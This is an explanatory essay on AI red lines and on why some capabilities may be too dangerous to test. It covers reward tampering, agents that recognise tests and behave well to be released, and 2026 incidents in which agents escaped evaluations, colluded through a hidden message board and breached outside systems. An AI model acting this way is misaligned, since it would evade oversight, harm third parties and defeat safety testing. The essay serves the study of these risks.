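# AI capabilities too dangerous to experiment with: how a red-line list could be justified and defined

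## What it means to abstain from experimenting with a capability

An AI red line is a limit that people who build or use artificial intelligence must not cross, either permanently or until a stated condition is met. Scientists, companies and governments have proposed such limits for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, and self-replication, in which a system copies itself without permission. Ordinary safety regulation allows the work under conditions, such as a test before sale. Abstention is stricter because a developer leaves a whole class of experiments undone, however good the available safeguards are, and gives up whatever those experiments would have taught. Anyone who proposes abstention has to say exactly what people would refrain from doing, and then show which capabilities warrant it.

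### What should the law forbid?

In *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022), Karl von Wendt asked what a global law against creating "dangerous AI" should forbid everyone to do, at least until researchers solve the alignment problem (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend). He also asked how anyone would recognise a dangerous system, or the plans for one. Von Wendt writes science fiction as Karl Olsberg, and his interviewer Reinhard Heil also calls him an activist. He thought it likely that within twenty years people would be able to build an AI that threatens human existence before they knew how to control it. In that case only collective restraint would prevent a catastrophe, and people cannot refrain from something they cannot identify.

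He expected a good answer to help even without a law. Hardly anybody drinks aquarium cleaner, because nearly everybody understands that the risk far exceeds the benefit, and no investor would knowingly pay for the end of the world. One reader who commented on *Where are the red lines for AI?* granted that far fewer people have access to large amounts of computing power than to aquarium cleaner, but expected that "some idiot" would go ahead sooner or later. The objection is fair, because a single exception could be enough to defeat a red line against an existential threat, whereas the few people who ignore common sense about poison mostly harm themselves.

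Von Wendt gave three reasons against drawing the line at human-level intelligence. First, the phrase can lead people to think that AI will become dangerous only when science fully understands the human brain. Second, it doesn't account for how far AI already exceeds people in narrow fields. He imagined a system, superhuman at strategy and persuasion, that manipulates people into a nuclear war although it cannot recognise an image or control a robot. Third, a system that reached human level in general problem-solving would already be vastly superhuman in memory, speed of thought and access to data, so the line would come too late. He concluded that the boundary between harmless and dangerous AI must lie somewhere below human level.

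This argument depends mostly on the nuclear-war case. If a narrow system could cause a catastrophe, then human-level ability is not necessary for danger. One coherent example is enough to establish that, though this one is a thought experiment. The reader who doubted the force of common sense also challenged the conclusion with the opposite case, an AI that has learned to predict what a skilled human would do next and then does it. Such an AI might match people in most domains and pose no existential threat, because it would keep behaving like a person. It might also prove unstable, and the reader saw no good evidence either way. If a stable imitator is possible, von Wendt's claim that the line must lie below human level fails as a general rule. That would not make human level a better criterion, because it would be neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

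Von Wendt instead offered seven properties that might affect how dangerous a system is: the breadth of its capabilities, its complexity, its opacity to observers, its knowledge of the world, its strategic awareness, its stability over time and its computing power. Strategic awareness meant that a system to some extent recognizes itself as part of its environment and as necessary to its own plans, which gives it reasons to seek power or to prevent people from switching it off. He gave no thresholds for these properties and did not know how they interact.

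Von Wendt deliberately left out one property, connection to the outside world. He argued that if a system would be dangerous with access to the internet, to robots or to people, it is already dangerous without it, because somebody could provide that access, by accident or by design, without altering the system itself. Cutting off access is therefore a way of containing the danger, and one he regarded as inherently insecure. He compared such a system to dynamite, which people rightly treat as dangerous even with no match nearby. If he is right, a laboratory cannot take a system off a red-line list by disconnecting it from the outside world.

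A commenter named Remmelt raised three objections. First, the argument seemed to assume that the dangerous system already exists, while red lines ought to stop anyone from creating it, with a wide margin for the unknown and for people who will try to cross anyway. Second, Remmelt argued that the comparison with dynamite fails because dynamite is explosive from the day it is made and then stays mostly inert, while a self-learning system would acquire its most dangerous abilities gradually, through long interaction with the world at many points of contact. Third, a system can have hidden faults that stay latent through test runs until rare circumstances set them off. For example, an agent in a video game learned to fetch a coin that always happened to lie beside the right-hand wall, but it went for the wall when the setting changed.

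Von Wendt replied that he had assumed nothing about existing systems and had not meant dynamite as a model of AI. He thought the hidden faults supported his view, because if a system can look sound in training and fail elsewhere, people should treat it as dangerous even when it shows no sign of trouble. Remmelt stood by the point about how dangerous abilities develop.

Von Wendt's argument mostly concerns a finished system and Remmelt's concerns one that is still learning, so both can be right. Connection to the world may help a system develop a dangerous ability, and disconnecting it may do little once it has that ability. A drafter who accepted both points would restrict the conditions of training and refuse to count isolation as proof of safety. Events have since given some support to that refusal. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*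 (2026) relays an account by the UN's scientific panel on AI of agents built by OpenAI that broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source platform. One escape does not prove that every barrier will fail, but it makes it hard to assume that a system under test is cut off from the world.

### Capability, propensity, behaviour, use and input

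Von Wendt's seven properties are of several kinds. Computing power is something developers put into a system, strategic awareness is closer to something the system can do, and opaqueness depends partly on the tools observers have. A law has to distinguish between these kinds because prohibiting one may not affect the others. The table follows one example, the discovery of zero-day flaws. These are software flaws that the software's makers do not know about, so called because the makers have had no days to repair them.

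| Term | What it refers to | The example | A rule in these terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do when someone, or the system itself, tries to get it done, whether or not it ever does it | Set to work on a program, the system finds an unknown flaw | Nobody may build a system that finds such flaws above a fixed level of skill |
| Propensity | What a system tends to do when it is free to choose | Asked to tidy a database, the system goes looking for flaws unprompted | Nobody may build a system that hunts for flaws unasked |
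| Behaviour | What a system does on a particular occasion | One night the system finds a flaw in a hospital's server and enters through it | Systems must not enter computers without the owner's permission |
| Use | What people do with a system | A software firm runs it on its own code; a thief runs it on a bank's | Nobody may run it on other people's software without consent |
| Training input | What goes into making a system | Computing power and a large collection of program code | Nobody may train a system with more than a fixed amount of computing power |

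The rule about capability is the broadest. It applies even to a system that has never harmed anyone, and it takes the tool away from defenders as well as attackers, since repairing an unknown flaw and exploiting it both begin with finding it. These are serious drawbacks, and drafters look for ways to reduce them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, lists the discovery and exploitation of zero-day flaws that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles" as one example of a possible limit. This wording spares much defensive work, but it also makes the limit depend on how fast other people repair their software, so a system could exceed the limit, or fall back within it, without changing.

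Testers can easily mistake propensity for capability, because a system that does not look for flaws during a test may still be able to find them. Propensity can also change quickly, since anyone with enough access can give the system new instructions or train it further. A rule about propensity therefore offers weak protection against someone who steals a system. The rule matters much more when a system acts on its own, because a very capable system with no tendency to break into hospitals poses a different risk from one that does so whenever it can.

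Part of the difficulty with behaviour is that sources define the word differently. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues separate unacceptable uses, which are misuses by people, from unacceptable behaviours, which are actions a system must not take even to fulfil a human request. Their example of such a behaviour is an AI agent spying through a webcam to help somebody with a legitimate errand. They would police uses mainly with penalties after the event, and behaviours with both penalties and design requirements that apply beforehand. The *Global Call* also separates uses from behaviours, but it defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capabilities. A system that could break into a network but reliably never does complies with a rule against the behaviour of breaking in, but it may violate a rule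 about what systems can do. Only the second kind of rule gives a developer a reason not to build the system.

Limiting training inputs is convenient because a developer can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before it begins. But computing power is only a proxy for a capability such as finding software flaws, and the two don't necessarily rise together. A small system trained on program code may find more flaws than a very large one trained on weather records, so a limit on inputs will sometimes allow systems that have the capability and block systems that lack it.

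### The four stages of an experiment

For the purposes of a red line, experimenting with a capability means taking any step that creates it, draws it out or exercises it. The four such steps are training, testing, internal use and release. In training, a developer adjusts a model until it does well at a task such as programming, and the model may also become skilled at spotting errors, whether or not anyone wanted that. In testing, staff or outside evaluators give the model sample programs and try to get the best performance they can from it. In internal use, the company's own engineers run the model on their own code, perhaps as an agent with access to the company's machines. In release, the company makes the model available to customers or to anyone who wants to download it.

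Many proposals focus on release. In September 2026, a group of national leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Several of the sample limits in the *Global Call* forbid the "deployment" or the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous systems. If the rule covered only release, a company could still train a system with a forbidden ability and run it every day on its own premises. A single theft or careless connection could then make that ability available to everybody else, which is the situation von Wendt compared to dynamite. The rule would also not cover agents that escape from a testing environment, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

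A ban that covered only testing would be worse than no ban, because developers could keep training and selling systems while nobody was allowed to find out what those systems could do.

Training seems like the right stage to intervene, because a capability that is never created doesn't need guarding, but this approach leaves two gaps. First, existing models may have abilities that nobody has noticed, and a tester with better instructions or tools can draw these out without further training. Second, it is hard to define what the ban covers. A developer who trains a general programming assistant has no separate step called "learning to find flaws" that a law could prohibit. The law must therefore either limit some input to training, which is an inaccurate way to target the capability, or forbid a result that may not be apparent until training is over.

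A ban on internal use alone would let a company sell a system that its own engineers were not allowed to run. It is the least likely of the four to be proposed. But leaving internal use out of other rules matters a great deal, because a system with wide access inside a company and few people watching it can do harm that customers never see.

Full abstention covers all four stages, which closes the gaps between them. But if nobody may test for the capability, nobody can establish by testing whether a particular system has it.

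### Three forms of red line

Red lines also differ in what would lift them. Some are permanent bans. According to the *Global Call*, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans, never AI systems, would make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. Other bans last until someone shows that the activity is safe. Von Wendt's imagined law would prohibit dangerous AI at least until there was a feasible and safe solution to the alignment problem. A less demanding red line is a halt until named safeguards exist. Under OpenAI's rules, the company is to stop further development of models with a critical level of cyber-offensive ability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

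The three need different justifications. Anyone defending a permanent ban has to argue that no later discovery could change the verdict. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, because the objection concerns who should decide whether to use them, and a more accurate machine does not answer it. The argument is much harder to make for the discovery of software flaws, because the objection is to a harm that better defences might reduce.

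A ban until safety is shown leaves room for discovery, but much depends on what would count as showing it. If nobody can describe a solution to the alignment problem well enough to recognise one, the ban is permanent in practice. Von Wendt would put the burden of proof on the people who want to build the system, who would have to show that their containment and control measures were fail-safe. A halt until named safeguards exist requires only a check that each one is in place. This makes the halt the easiest of the three to administer, but also the easiest to satisfy too soon, particularly when the company that wants to resume work has drawn up the list. The safeguards can also all be in place while the system itself remains as dangerous as before.

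Advocates do not always say which form they want, so people who agree that there should be red lines may be agreeing to different things. The *Global Call* defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", which describes a permanent ban, but it also cites OpenAI's halt as evidence that companies have begun to implement red lines.

### From the Beijing statement to the end of 2026

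The idea entered policy through a meeting of scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading researchers from several countries. In 2024 it published a statement in Beijing calling for several red lines. At the AI summit in Seoul that year, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. More than 300 prominent people have backed it, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science). It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In their own plan, the organisers hoped only that by then a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a joint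 statement by willing ministers would launch them.

The general idea gained considerable support in September 2026. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later 22 political leaders endorsed the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a non-binding request that UN members explore an institution that could bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. It does not specify the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch, according to the Hindustan Times. The same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). On 23 September the Security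 Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, where, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser warned against any drift towards global governance.

Diplomacy in autumn 2026 produced declarations and longer timetables. In a joint declaration dated 9 November, governments reaffirmed a "common responsibility" for building safe AI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). On 21 November, diplomats in Geneva, who have discussed a possible limit on autonomous weapons for well over a decade, agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop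 a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), a timetable that runs past the deadline in the *Global Call*. On 24 November, he was still urging states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

As far as public reporting shows, governments had not reached an international agreement on AI red lines by the start of December 2026. The organisers had hoped the lines would be defined at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

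## Why some capabilities may be unsafe to test at all

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argues that tests of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent are unlikely to uncover its most dangerous tendencies. It concludes that developers should not be allowed to build such an agent. Michael Cohen, the lead author and a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the article with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

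The five define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. The main example in current research is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them and learns to act in ways that earn more. An agent can meet this definition without being harmful. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows which ones or how to make them.

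### From reward to the removal of humans

The argument starts from the difference between what people want and what an agent can observe. Cohen illustrates it with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between zero and one that correctly reports how good the world is, and a camera sends the number to an AI agent tasked with raising it. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses equally well: reward comes from improving the world, or reward comes from whatever number reaches the camera. The hypotheses predict different rewards only when something interferes with the signal. If the agent has a card reading "1" hung in front of the lens, it receives full reward whatever happens to the world.

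The problem in this example is that any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel, and the agent can interfere with that channel. A badly chosen goal is not the cause, since the box is always right. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent of this kind and finds that no observation could refute the hypothesis that its goal is the reward itself.

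People would presumably take the card away, so the *Science* article holds that an advanced system told to maximise its reward, and from which people at some point withhold reward, has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. Once the reward is at its maximum, the agent only has to keep it there. The chance of an interruption never falls quite to zero, and the agent can always lower it a little more by using more energy. An agent with no hostility towards anyone can therefore end up competing with people for resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 work, describes this contest as leaving people without the energy to grow food.

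Cohen and his co-authors argue that long-term planning agents in general have this incentive. An agent with any long-range goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or change its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.

The conclusion rests on several assumptions, which Cohen lists in the interviews. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it must gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that tampering with its inputs would benefit it, and experimenting with those inputs must not have extreme downsides for it. There must be some course of action that would give it control of human infrastructure, and it must be good enough to beat the people trying to stop it. An agent that fails one of these conditions may be safe, and Cohen has spent much of his career looking for designs that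 do.

### The testing dilemma

An agent may not act on an incentive, so a regulator would want to know whether a particular agent would. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from the Berkeley centre where Cohen and Russell work, asks how testers can learn whether a system would try to bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. If the test includes a real opportunity, the agent may take it, and the test itself would then cause the disaster. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises this has good reason to behave well so that it will be released.

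Cohen considered whether testers could trick the agent into believing that its actions affected the real world when they were confined to a sealed environment. He expected this to work until an agent noticed the trick. Even if researchers published hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method worked on the most advanced agents of the day, he thought it "totally predictable" that the results would not apply to agents able to recognise a test.

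As agents get better at recognising tests, a passed test becomes weaker evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose testers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is dangerous, and suppose that a safe agent always passes while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. If a dangerous agent has an even chance of recognising the test, a pass lowers the testers' estimate to about 5 per cent. If it recognises the test 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. Passing ten different tests would lower it to roughly 6 per cent if the agent's chances of recognising each were independent. They probably would not be, since an agent that has worked out how testers build their environments may recognise all ten. A failed test remains highly informative in this calculation, because only a dangerous agent fails. The numbers are invented, but this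 asymmetry between passes and failures is general.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) disputes the assumption, which it finds in recent American and European rules, that benchmarks can validate the safety of AI the way crash tests verify the safety of cars. One reason for doubt is that an AI system may recognize a test and behave differently during it. A car can't do this in a crash test, but Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel engines to run cleanly when the software detected an emissions test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road, which they could do because a few dirty cars do little damage. The equivalent for an agent capable of taking over infrastructure would be to run it in real conditions, and that would itself be dangerous.

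An agent might also pass a safety test without recognising that it is being tested. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that an agent could behave harmlessly until a fixed date after its release, or misbehave only when its supervisors were not paying attention. More realistic test environments would not solve either problem.

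### What the proposal would forbid

Cohen and his co-authors propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. A system would count as dangerously capable if its developers had trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities, so nobody would have to demonstrate those abilities first. The limit therefore applies at the training stage. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that thieves could steal a dangerous model once it exists, including one that a company built deliberately for safety research.

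In the interview, Cohen described how a legislator might draw the boundary. Researchers would list the capabilities that indicate an ability to escape human control, then estimate the resources and the kind of training required to produce them. Everyone could proceed below some amount of computing power. He called computing power a crude measure and was unsure where the limit should lie, suggesting first 10 to the power of 20-something operations and then perhaps 30-something. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt regardless of size. He expected the ban to cover some harmless agents. He was not optimistic that anyone could draw a very tight boundary, but he thought it was too risky for governments to wait for one.

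Osogami takes the article to mean that certain agents should never be developed, but Cohen said that governments should relax the rules once better theory could give confidence that an agent was safe. Because of the testing dilemma, a developer could not earn an exemption by running a long series of successful trials, and confidence would have to come from understanding how the agent works.

### Objections to the premises

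The most common objection is that current AI systems do not maximise reward. In the *Hear This Idea* interview, the host raised an argument by the alignment researcher Alex Turner that trained systems do not aim at reward. On this view, training is more like breeding dogs than giving them treats. The breeder keeps the dogs that do best at a task, and the dogs need not know they are being selected, let alone want to be. Humans seem to be a similar case. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible.

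Cohen replied that the word "reward" causes some of the disagreement. To succeed at a long series of unfamiliar video games, an agent must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it is supposed to do in each one. An agent that acts to raise the score it sees could also interfere with what it sees, whatever we call its motive. He added that it would take remarkable evidence to show that a system could beat every human at maximising reward without trying to. He considers evolution slow and clumsy. It had no chance to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate and train on situations that have never occurred.

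This reply is stronger for agents that keep working out their goals after training than for agents whose goals became fixed early. Cohen accepts that a strong built-in bias could limit a chess program's goals to chess, but he expects agents with such biases to be less capable across varied tasks. He may be right, but the argument for a ban depends on this forecast about which designs will succeed.

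Another objection is that large language models first learn to predict text written by people, and reinforcement learning adjusts them afterwards. In 2024 Cohen himself called them reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and attributed their strength to imitating human text. Developers also penalise a model during reinforcement learning for straying from the original predictor. If the predictor behaves like a decent person, a final model that stays close to it might seem unlikely to attempt a coup.

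*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this safeguard. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent chose them rather than the predictor. It is the average of log(π/β) over the agent's actions, where π and β are the probabilities that the agent and the predictor, respectively, give an action. Suppose a trustworthy person would never take a certain disastrous action. A predictor that has seen only a limited sample of that person's behaviour cannot rule the action out, so it might give it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, because π always equals β and the logarithm is zero. Yet it takes the disastrous action one time in a thousand, and its KL divergence from the person is infinite because the person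 gives that action zero probability.

The problem grows in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor has to leave more possibilities open and a reward-seeking agent can exploit them. More training data helps only slowly, because simple events without precedent keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. To test whether the theory applied in practice, the researchers used reinforcement learning on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. The researchers described the result as bad though not catastrophic, and acknowledged that systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that a link to human text guarantees safety, but it doesn't establish that the link would fail in the way described in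 the *Science* article.

Cohen and his allies also differ on how safe imitation is. He told the *Hear This Idea* hosts that he had found no convincing argument against pure imitators. No human has taken over the world, so a system that did would be making a glaring error in its imitation. But he also co-authored *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which warns that even a system that only imitates human goals could become superhuman, because many copies of it could run in parallel and exchange information quickly. Ordinary human failings would then be dangerous. If this is right, the exemption for imitators in Cohen's proposed law is too generous.

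### Early warnings and other evidence

Cohen doubted that researchers could learn about the danger from weaker agents that try to tamper with their rewards and fail while the stakes are low. An agent that cannot take over the world gets shut down when it does something that looks bad, so a sensible agent of moderate ability would behave well. Since the incentive argument predicts this good behaviour, observing it would give no reassurance about stronger agents.

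By Cohen's reasoning, moderately capable agents behave well because misconduct would not benefit them, so observers should see little of it. Yet Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems engaged in deception, and one case in which a developer's model tried unsuccessfully to tamper with its own reward. These systems evidently did not make the calculation that Cohen attributed to agents of their kind. This helps testers, since clumsy agents reveal problems early. But an agent that later stops misbehaving in tests may have become either safer or just less clumsy, so the absence of problems is limited evidence of safety.

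Besides observing behaviour, testers can examine a network's internal workings for signs that it represents the situation as a test, if they know what those signs look like. They can also reason from the agent's design. Cohen argues against long-term planning agents this way, but such reasoning can also support the case that an agent is safe to test. One of his designs puts an agent in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent is designed to maximise only the reward it receives during the current session, which ends before the door opens. It might understand how its words could affect the outside world, but affecting the outside world would not increase its reward. Developers could then adjust the agent until it became useful, and its mistakes might mislead the operator without threatening everyone else.

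Cohen names one of the design's weak points, which is that an agent that optimizes for the next hour may be dangerous if it can break the clock that ends the session. Someone has to establish that the room and the clock will withstand the agent, but this is an engineering question that people can investigate without giving an agent a chance at real power.

Cohen is less hopeful about using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, an approach that OpenAI's alignment team pursued by having weaker agents oversee stronger ones. If the overseers also maximise reward, the strongest agent can seize control and set every agent's reward to the maximum. It can always offer the overseers more reward than people can, in exchange for not intervening. This objection assumes that the overseers maximise reward, so the dispute over the first premise applies here too.

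### Shorter leashes and AI without goals

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, accepts the testing dilemma and proposes regulating how long an agent may act before a person has to step in. He wants a rule that depends less on computing power. Developers increasingly improve an agent by letting it reason for longer when it is in use, which a limit on training does not cover. A limit on computation during use would be hard to apply because an agent can store the results of one run for another, several people can run copies in parallel, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the difference between training and use.

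Under his scheme, a developer first lists the actions an agent may take, such as searching the web or producing a document, and excludes any that are dangerous in themselves. A cap limits how many actions the agent may take in a row. It may take up to *T* actions on its own once there is sufficient evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. A regulator would review the list of actions, the cap and the evidence. The agent could count its actions and shut down at the limit.

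Unlike testing, the cap restricts even an agent that has deceived everyone about its aims. Raising the cap is harder to justify, because the evidence for allowing a longer sequence comes from good behaviour over shorter ones, and Osogami warns that an agent may behave well until a chosen moment. A harmful plan of 1,000 steps may also begin with 999 that look ordinary. If a developer runs 1,200 agents with a limit of 100 steps each, together they can take 120,000 steps without any of them exceeding its limit. Osogami would therefore count the actions of cooperating agents jointly, but he has no solution for agents that come to cooperate by chance. He offers the scheme as a baseline for further research and does not claim that it solves the problem.

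Bengio and colleagues would rather not build agents with open-ended goals at all. They propose a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities without acting to change it. One part generates theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their own uncertainty. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including research into safer and more intelligent AI. It could also serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

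This proposal could ease the dilemma considerably, because a reliable guardrail would estimate the possible effects of an agent's action before anyone allowed it. It would also make abstention easier, since people could give up the agents and keep many of the benefits. But the proposal is a research plan, and its success depends on the system staying free of goals. To reduce the risk that it develops them, Bengio and colleagues would fix the training objective independently of interactions with the real world. They would also have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence, so that it could gain nothing by shaping events through its answers. They also argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to the single correct solution of its training problem.

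Even if all of this works, someone else could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and carry out the answer, which would turn the system from a scientist into part of an agent. Verifying that the system has no hidden goals also resembles the problem the system was meant to solve, although its designers would be trying to keep goals out, unlike the designers of a long-term planning agent, who put them in.

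### When tests did harm in 2026

Until 2026, the claim that a test might itself cause harm was mostly a prediction. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's agents and lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

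That motive is closer to Cohen's first premise than ordinary cheating would be. The agents focused on the mechanism that produced their score, and they broke into another organisation's computers along the way. Still, curiosity about a scorer falls well short of seizing control of it and defending it against people. The scale of the cooperation also matters to anyone who hopes to keep agents in check by having them watch one another, since some 700 agents joined in.

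On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had misconfigured the evaluations, which dated back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The testers had mistakenly given the models a real opportunity to do harm, which shows that a laboratory can run a dangerous test while believing it is safe.

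The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or roughly one for every six runs. Trivial and serious oversteps of an agent's instructions count equally in this figure, but the rate is still far too high to treat such actions as freak events.

Supporters of abstention can point out that containment failed with systems well below the level that worries Cohen, none of which took over human infrastructure. If laboratories cannot reliably contain today's agents during tests, they have little reason to be confident that they could contain much more capable ones, which would be better at finding gaps and could do more once outside.

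Supporters of testing can reply that people found the failures and stopped them, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. The agents left plenty of evidence, including tens of thousands of messages. Companies learned about a dangerous tendency from systems that did limited damage. Cohen had doubted that weaker agents would provide this kind of early warning.

The dates weaken this reply somewhat. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed the breaches more than three months after the start of the period in which they occurred. Such delays may be tolerable when the victims can repair their systems, but would not be if the first successful escape were irreversible. The record is also biased, since it includes only the incidents that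 somebody noticed.

The evidence from 2026 supports a narrower form of abstention than a ban on testing every capable agent. Tests clearly reveal misconduct in current agents, so the claim that testing is uninformative does not yet hold for them in general. The dilemma applies in full to an agent that can recognise a test and could also do irreversible damage if given a real opportunity. Much depends on which ability comes first. If agents become capable of irreversible harm while they are still poor at recognising tests, a well-sealed test may catch them. If they learn to recognise tests first, laboratories could keep recording passes long after those results had stopped being informative, and would need other grounds for deciding whether to build the next system.

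## How much confidence is enough, and who must supply it

An experiment can be too dangerous to run even when it will probably do no harm. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100 launches. At those odds 99 launches in 100 would succeed, but no airline could carry passengers with that failure rate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

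"Demonstrably too dangerous" must therefore mean that the chance of harm is too high for what is at stake, not that harm has been shown to be probable. Anyone who uses the phrase needs some way to say what chance is too high.

### The largest chance worth taking

Suppose an experiment brings a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. Its average value is *B* − *pL*, so anyone who wants the experiment to do more good than harm on average should refuse it when *p* exceeds *B*/*L*. If the loss would also wipe out the benefit, the limit is *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *B*.

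Suppose an experiment has a benefit of $10 billion and a possible loss of $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The limit on the chance of disaster is 10 billion divided by 100 trillion, or 1 in 10,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance would be ten times too high, even though the experiment would go well 999 times out of 1,000.

Developers rarely run only one experiment. If they ran 1,000 independent ones, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. On average, the benefits would still cover the losses, since the 1,000 experiments would bring in $10 trillion. But many people who would accept a single gamble at 1 in 10,000 would reject a nearly 1 in 10 chance of losing a year's world output, and if the loss were human extinction, nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. To keep the total risk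 below 1 per cent, a regulator would have to lower the limit for each experiment to about 1 in 100,000. A regulator who approves experiments one at a time can easily accept a total risk that nobody would have approved, which is one reason to draw a red line around a whole class of experiments.

Some regulators build this extra caution into their limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys the limits used in other industries, including a Dutch rule for nuclear accidents under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The rule allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Applying the same formula to eight billion deaths would give a limit below 1 in 10^22, and no evidence could show that an experiment met it. A limit has to be strict enough for the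 stakes, but it also has to be one that somebody can show has been met.

### Invented numbers, lost benefits and rivals

Nobody has measured *p* for a catastrophic AI experiment, so critics can fairly object that the rule compares one guess with the ratio of two others. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested figures based on expert judgement, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also a choice. The rule can also work with very rough numbers. If informed estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and the limit is 1 in 10,000, every estimate exceeds the limit, so the decision is the same.

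The complaint is stronger when naming an enormous loss is enough to win the argument. If *L* can be as large as anyone likes, even a tiny probability is enough to forbid anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that people should consider the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. The second point assumes the probabilities that critics dispute.

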